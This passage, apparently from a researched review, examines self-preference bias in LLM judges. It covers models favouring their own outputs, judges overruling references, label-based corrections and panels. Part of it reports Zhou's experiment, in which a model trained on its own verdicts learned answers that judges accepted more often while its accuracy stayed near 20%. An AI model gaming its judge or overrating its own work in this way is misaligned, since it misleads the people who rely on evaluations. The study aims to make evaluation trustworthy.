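| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its group, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LongCat both wrote highly rated answers but were in different groups.

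The baseline corrects only for inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues intend it to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so a preference for length raises the count in some pairs and lowers it in others. On average, the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

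The result also depends on which answers GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate as equal. If both overrate Claude's answers, Claude votes against those answers correctly, and its negative figure measures the other two models' error. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic one on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. That agreement is respectable, but some of the "equal" pairs may still differ in quality.

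The researchers also tested whether each judge could spot the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart. Seven of the twenty judges got fewer than 80% right, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, got 51%. The judges had to reply with a single letter, which may not suit reasoning models. Of the 13 judges that passed, six clearly favoured themselves and four clearly favoured others.

The paper's breakdown by task is hard to trust because the figures for Qwen3-235B-Thinking cannot all be right. The model's self-preference is 0.124 overall, but between 0.34 and 0.54 on each of the three task types that made up 86% of the prompts.

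### Yes-or-no criteria

In *rubric-based* judging, the judge works through a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "the response contains no commas", instead of comparing two answers or giving an overall score. One might expect this to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the idea with twelve models that both wrote and judged answers. (Pombal also led the work on metric interference.)

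The researchers measured how often the judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from models in other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For instruction following (IFEval) and code (LiveCodeBench), a program determined which criteria each answer had met. For medical conversations (HealthBench), five large models decided by majority vote.

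| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Most ratios for instructions are too uncertain to count as evidence. GPT-5's 1.47, for example, comes from seven wrong verdicts on 32 failed criteria.

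The ratio of 20 for code is so large because GPT-5 rarely passed failing programs from unrelated models. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those (38%) as passed. For unrelated models, the rate averaged 1.9%. GPT-5 was otherwise an excellent judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

Strong models also make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison on tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. The difficulty of the tests therefore explains only part of the effect. Each ratio comes from 209 to 247 tests. One faulty program can fail many tests, but the researchers calculated their margins of error as if every verdict were independent, so the true margins are probably wider.

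Even the part that remains may come from repeated misreading rather than a preference for its own text. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it the same way when judging and approve the resulting error. The same-wrong-answer control ruled this out, but this control does not, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. The distinction hardly matters to someone ranking programs, because GPT-5 gets undeserved marks either way.

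Nine of the judges had open weights, so the researchers could test directly whether familiarity explained the preference. They took the quarter of all outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, meaning the most predictable ones, and compared the judge's own outputs with other models' within that group. The ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical chat and 0.94 for instructions. Perplexity therefore did not explain the whole preference on code, although a judge's own outputs could still have had the lowest perplexity within the group. Too few of the judges' own outputs fell outside the group to test the other three quarters.

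Recognition fits the code results better. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly labelled an output as its own and 0.72 when it failed to recognise its own output. For medical chat, the two ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. Causation could also run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to label a program as its own if it already judges the program to be correct.

Self-preference changed scores as well as individual verdicts. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and gave GPT-5, the best model by the majority vote, 12.5 too few. General inaccuracy does not explain the extra points Gemma gave itself. An inaccurate judge tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones even without self-preference, but Gemma gave Llama 4 Maverick, which scored lower than Gemma,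 only 0.5 points too many.

### Relatives and self-written tests

A judge can favour models related to it. On code, GPT-5 wrongly marked failed tests as passed for GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, at 11.9 times its rate for unrelated models. When GPT-oss-120B judged GPT-5, the ratio was 9.0, higher than the 6.0 for its own programs. Correctly recognising its own work cannot explain why a judge favours a related model's work more than its own. Similar training, and the shared mistakes that come with it, seem a likelier cause.

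Two models can also be related because one learned from the other. Developers often train a new model on text generated by an existing one, then use the existing model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues named the resulting bias *preference leakage* in a paper of that title (ICLR 2026). Pombal and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the paper showed that judges favour models trained on data the judges had generated. A rule against self-judging would not prevent this bias, because the judge and the trained model are different models.

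Cross-judging, as in the tests on BART and T5 summaries, can separate self-preference from quality. Researchers can train two copies of the same base model, each on data from a different teacher model, and have both teachers judge the outputs of both copies. If each teacher prefers its own student, at least one of them is not judging by quality alone.

A model may write a test as well as judge the answers. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025) studied this for translation into English from languages with little training data, and found that such tests favour the model that wrote them. The model's texts and its judging each contributed to the bias, and combining them made it larger. One cause was that the texts varied too little. A fair judge would not fully remove the bias, because the texts may still suit the model that wrote them.

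### Where the results conflict

Some models behave consistently across studies. Gemma judges favoured themselves on open-ended tasks in Roytburg's, Yang's and Pombal's studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers more harshly than others' in Yang's study and slightly more harshly in Pombal's. Yet it overrated its own code, and Claude Opus 4.6 overrated its own summaries. Whether Claude favours itself therefore depends on the version and the task.

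The conflict is sharper for Llama-3.1-8B, which two studies tested on prompts from AlpacaEval. Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of 7 points in its own favour, while Yang and colleagues found that it favoured others by 6. Both results were statistically significant. Yang's figure probably deserves less weight, since this judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 16% of the baseline pairs. The studies also covered different cases. Roytburg's figure comes from answers that other LLMs had rated as worse, and Yang's from answers rated as equal.

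The studies also disagree about how model strength relates to self-preference. Chen and Roytburg found more self-preference in larger models when their answers were wrong, while Yang found no relation between quality and self-preference. Both findings can be true if strong models favour their own answers most when those answers are clearly wrong, but nobody has tested both on the same models and questions.

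Results are most confusing when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. In Chen's experiments, reasoning cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 from 57% to 19%. Roytburg and colleagues found that the same judge's rate fell only from 50% to 47%, while its excess over the control rose from 9 points to 19. In Pombal's tests on instructions, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1 to 1.6. Reasoning may remove ordinary mistakes faster than it removes favouritism. If a judge's approval rate fell from 40% to 20% for its own wrong answers and from 30% to 10% for other models' wrong answers, it would make far fewer errors, but the excess would stay at 10 points and the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 2.

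Judges that still favoured themselves under Roytburg's control typically did so by an excess of about 10 points. This has a modest effect when the judge is better than its opponents. The excess adds 2 points to the judge's win rate if its answers should lose 20% of comparisons, and 7 points if they should lose 70%.

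## What references, human labels and changes to the judge can repair

The most direct way to stop a metric favouring its own model's outputs is to judge them against a standard from outside the model. Deutsch and colleagues therefore advise researchers to pay for human references where none exist, and to stop using reference-free scores to decide which of two systems is better. They would still use those scores as diagnostic statistics to help explain how a system behaves, but not as targets to maximise.

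Their example is the perplexity of a summary under a large language model. It is worth reporting as a measure of how predictable the text is to that model, but it should not guide research on fluency, because it would rate the language model itself as the most fluent summariser. They still approve of using quality estimation to flag faulty translations, where an editor may receive the wrong sentences because of a biased score, but the score does not determine which system is judged best.

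Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that the advice does not help with every quality. Fluency and faithfulness to an article, for example, do not depend on a reference, so collecting one adds little. The researchers have no unbiased automatic measure for such qualities.

### When systems overtake the reference

Human references have a similar weakness. A reference-based metric treats the reference as the ideal answer, so a translation that improves on it can score lower for being different. This mattered little while human translators were clearly better than machines.

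*REBEAL* (2026) looked at how human references ranked in the 2022 to 2024 WMT evaluations in which annotators marked individual errors. In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references for three language pairs came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Depending on the language pair, 18.6% to 86.7% of reference segments contained at least one error. Every set of references included content that was not in the source.

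Those rankings may underrate the human translators. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations had become more accurate than the human reference but were still clearly less fluent. It also found that scores based on marked errors follow accuracy more closely than fluency. A human reference may therefore still be a good model of style even when machine translations are more accurate.

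A flawed reference can still be used to rank systems well if its errors differ from theirs, just as an inaccurate judge can if its errors are independent of theirs. If a human translator skips a clause, the competing systems probably haven't made the same mistake, whereas another translation model may well make the same mistakes they do. The value of human references therefore depends on their independence as well as their quality, and they are less independent when the translator starts from machine output.

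### Judges that overrule the reference

An LLM judge can ignore the reference, whereas BLEU is computed from it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with thirteen judges and four collections of factual questions. They replaced the true reference answer with a false one, such as another person's name, and told the judges to grade candidates by that reference. Half the candidates matched it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

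The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false answer was picked at random from answers of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

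The judges erred mostly by rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. Accuracy fell less when the false answer was plausible and when the question was about facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's accuracy drop on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. This is true of size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones, but some models largely avoid the problem. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every collection, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

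In normal use the reference is usually right, and a judge that overruled a false one would be doing something useful. Evaluation depends more on whether a judge accepts a true reference when the judge itself is mistaken. To provide some evidence on this, the researchers also took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the true reference. They had the judge grade candidates twice, once with the true reference and once with its own answer as the reference. Accuracy was almost the same both times. The researchers take this to mean that judges follow a reference that matches their own answer, but it also means that the judges followed a reference that contradicted their answer about equally well. Perhaps the judges were unsure of those answers and followed the reference for that reason. If so, the remaining danger is a judge that is confident and wrong, for example about a fact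 that has changed since its training.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's average score without anyone knowing why the judge is biased. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores a large number N of a system's outputs, and people label a small random sample of n further outputs, which the judge also scores. If s is the true score of an output and s̃ the judge's score, the estimate of the system's true average is

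θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the outputs that only the judge scored, and the second runs over the labelled outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* writes the same formula as the judge's average score minus its measured error.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200, of which the judge accepts 164 (82%) and the people accept 144 (72%). The judge's acceptance rate is 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 10 = 70%. The people's labels alone would have given 72%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge accepted slightly more of the sample than of the other answers, which suggests that the sample contained too many good answers.

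How much the judge helps depends on how often it is right about individual answers. Suppose that in the sample it wrongly accepted 27 answers and wrongly rejected 7. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 2.9 points, against 3.2 for the human labels alone. Researchers can get a more precise result by combining the two estimates in the proportion that minimises the variance. Here that gives the corrected estimate a weight of 0.63 and produces a result of 70.7%. This combined estimate is as precise as one from about 284 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 84 extra labels.

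The correction removes self-preference from the average along with every other bias, because it measures their total effect. But each system being evaluated needs its own labelled sample, because a judge may overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 3. Ranking ten systems with 200 labels each therefore takes 2,000 labels. The correction also does not change individual verdicts, so it cannot help a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of several outputs.

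### Why the saving is at most a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores across one system's outputs, with each output scored as right or wrong. Then n labels combined with the judge are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it, however many outputs the judge scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.30 and the limit is 286 labels. No other unbiased method can beat this limit if the labelled outputs are a random sample.

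They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. To see why, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge marks ten of the 100 answers wrongly. The judge is right 90% of the time in each row below.

| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Most that each label is worth |
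|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 correct answers, catches all 10 wrong ones | 0.44 | 1.80 labels |
| Rejects 5 correct answers, misses 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 label |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. If the system and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the best-case figure would be 1.98. A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge is informative. The judge in the last row accepts everything, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

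Dorner and colleagues calculated this limit on MMLU for several leading models as judges. It was below two, often far below, except when those models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the truth, the limit came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge on MMLU, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5.

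These tests used models from 2024, but the proof applies to any models for which judging is about as hard as the task. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more where judging is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Under a more general version of their theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can cut the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

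Choosing which outputs to label can also help. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends using automatic scores to organise a simple sample for human labelling, which could mean labelling some outputs from each range of scores. Dorner and colleagues tried a version of this for frontier models and rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge.

The proof does not cover methods that accept a small bias. In one such method, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*) estimate the system's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when they also split the outputs by the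 judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Anyone using this method to rank systems would need to check that the bias is similar for each system.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed number of human labels. One averages the labels directly, and the other uses them to measure a judge's error rates and correct its scores. The corrected judge was more precise than direct averaging only for some combinations of error rates and system accuracy. The labels were essential either way, because without them nobody can tell how large the judge's bias is.

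### Answering before judging

When a judge's verdicts also train the system, correcting the average is not enough, because the system learns from each verdict. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on its own verdicts about grade-school maths problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key, and then learned to prefer the answers it accepted to those it rejected. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low and produced many wrong answers that it could mistakenly accept.

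After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy, which Zhou checked against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers had become shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not rise faster than accuracy. The gap between acceptance and accuracy had therefore widened because of the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

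When told to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if in doubt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a subset of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the system's, and counted the system's answer as correct only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the system's answer in both setups.

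The second procedure also based the verdict on matching two answers instead of on the judge's opinion, which may explain some of the improvement. The test was also favourable, because the judge solved 93% of the problems when allowed to work through them, while the system it judged, the same model without reasoning, solved about 20%.

These results complicate the account in *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), which models a judge without a reference as a hidden solver. In that account, which covers only tasks with a single right answer, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depends on its ability to answer the question. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all the problems but still accepted most of the wrong answers, so being able to solve a problem is not enough if the judge doesn't solve it before reaching a verdict.

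### If the judge cannot solve the task

Zhou gives a bound on how often a judge that answers first can accept a wrong answer. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake. It cannot do that more often than it is wrong at all, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − a

where a is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the system got wrong. With a at 0.93, the limit is 0.07, and the measured 0.012 is well inside it.

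The bound guarantees little when the judge is weak. If the judge solves 30% of those problems, it might accept up to 70% of the wrong answers. A strong system's mistakes are also likely to be on the hardest problems, where a is lowest, so the bound is weakest for strong systems, which are the hardest to judge.

The bound also leaves out correct answers that the judge rejects because it could not reach them. Suppose a judge solves 40 of 100 problems. System A solves those 40 and 40 others, while system B solves those 40 and only 10 others. Suppose also that when a system and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as pairs of models did on the HELM data. The judge then credits A with 40 correct answers and 12 shared mistakes, for a total of 52, and B with 40 correct answers and 30 shared mistakes, for a total of 70. B scores higher even though A solves 30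 more problems. A judge that answers first uses its own answers as the answer key, and Dorner and colleagues proved that a ranking can be reversed in that setting.

Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected the one it judged best. When the same model was the judge, its acceptance rate for the selected programs was 0.588 higher than the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge solve each problem first raised this gap to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, solving first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. A 14-billion-parameter judge that solved first had almost the same gap, 0.225.

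The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which translations and summaries do not have. A judge that first wrote its own translation and compared the candidate with it would be using a pseudo-reference, and would favour candidates that resembled its own text. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of runnable tests, but leaves this to future work.

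### Other model families and panels

A judge from another company may still share the mistakes of the model it evaluates. In the maths experiment, training a model to produce answers that Qwen would accept also made other judges accept more of its wrong answers. Zhou found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%.

A panel combines several judges. If one of five judges favours its own model by 10 points, averaging reduces the advantage to 2 points, and leaving out that judge's vote on its own model removes it. A panel can also outvote mistakes, provided that the judges make different ones. Zhou tried the strictest kind of panel, in which Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, only slightly fewer than the 57% for Llama alone. With independent errors,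 it would have accepted 47%. (The 55% comes from the most favourable of three training runs, and the average was 65%.)

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Averaging nine votes with a pairwise correlation of 0.39 would give the same 2.2 figure.

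Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and those from MiniMax, a stronger judge, at 0.66 to 0.71. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the effect of one judge's favouritism, but it is poor at finding mistakes the models share.

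### Scoring one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style may sway one general judgement more easily than five specific ones.

They tested this on four of the judges that had strongly favoured their own outputs. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and all four judges improved. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

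Much of the average reduction comes from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three must have improved by roughly 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Their measure also counts only choices that stay the same when the two answers swap places, so a judge that became less consistent would appear less biased. The researchers report that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. This makes a general loss of judgment unlikely, but the judges could still have become less consistent on close pairs.

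Other corrections remove a specific preference, such as one for long answers, which can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that longer summaries in SummEval got better human ratings, with a correlation of 0.79. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. The same correction helped on another collection, where human raters did not favour length. Only human labels can show whether a preference the judge has is one that people share.

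### Adjusting a metric that helped to build the system

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction for metric interference. They tested it on Unbabel's Tower, which had used COMET to choose its translations for WMT 2024.

The method uses translations that nobody selected with COMET, so selection has not interfered with their COMET scores. It trains a statistical model to predict those scores from four other metrics, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and requires no human ratings. It then replaces the COMET scores of every system in the contest with the model's predictions. If COMET rates a Tower translation much higher than the other four metrics would suggest, this replacement removes the excess.

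Pombal and colleagues checked the results against the human ratings, using all pairs of systems that included Tower.

| Score | All pairs | Pairs with the best systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |

The figures are soft pairwise accuracy. In this main test, the adjustment made no difference over all pairs and improved the comparison with the best systems by less than one point. Another version, which learned from every other system in the contest and used only reference-based metrics, reached 0.866 over all pairs. But it was the best of many versions that the researchers tried on the same data, so its advantage may not carry over to another contest. The version that used only reference-free metrics scored 0.820, slightly worse than COMET with no adjustment. The other metrics can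 correct COMET only if they do not share its errors, and the reference-based ones seem to have been more useful for this.

### Safeguards that developers can train against

A change to the judge may stop working once developers use the changed judge to build systems. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes this argument about search engines, where LLM judges both rank results and evaluate the rankings. It notes that a developer can train a system against a panel, varied prompts or judges from other model families as easily as against a single judge. Its example of the circularity is BM25, a classic keyword search method, which would get a perfect score if the relevant documents were defined as its own top 20.

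Zhou's experiments support the argument for panels. When Zhou used the strict three-judge panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that played no part in the training also accepted more of them, 85% instead of 56%.

Having the judge answer first worked better. When Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the system's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. So training against a safeguard does not always defeat it, at least where the judge can solve the problems and answers can be matched exactly. However, the system's accuracy barely changed, even though the judge no longer rewarded its errors.

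For other tasks, the University of New Hampshire's page recommends checking the judge against new human judgments of the current systems in every evaluation cycle. Old judgments are not enough because developers can train on them, and a judge whose scores matched human judgments of last year's systems may not match them for systems built to score well on it.
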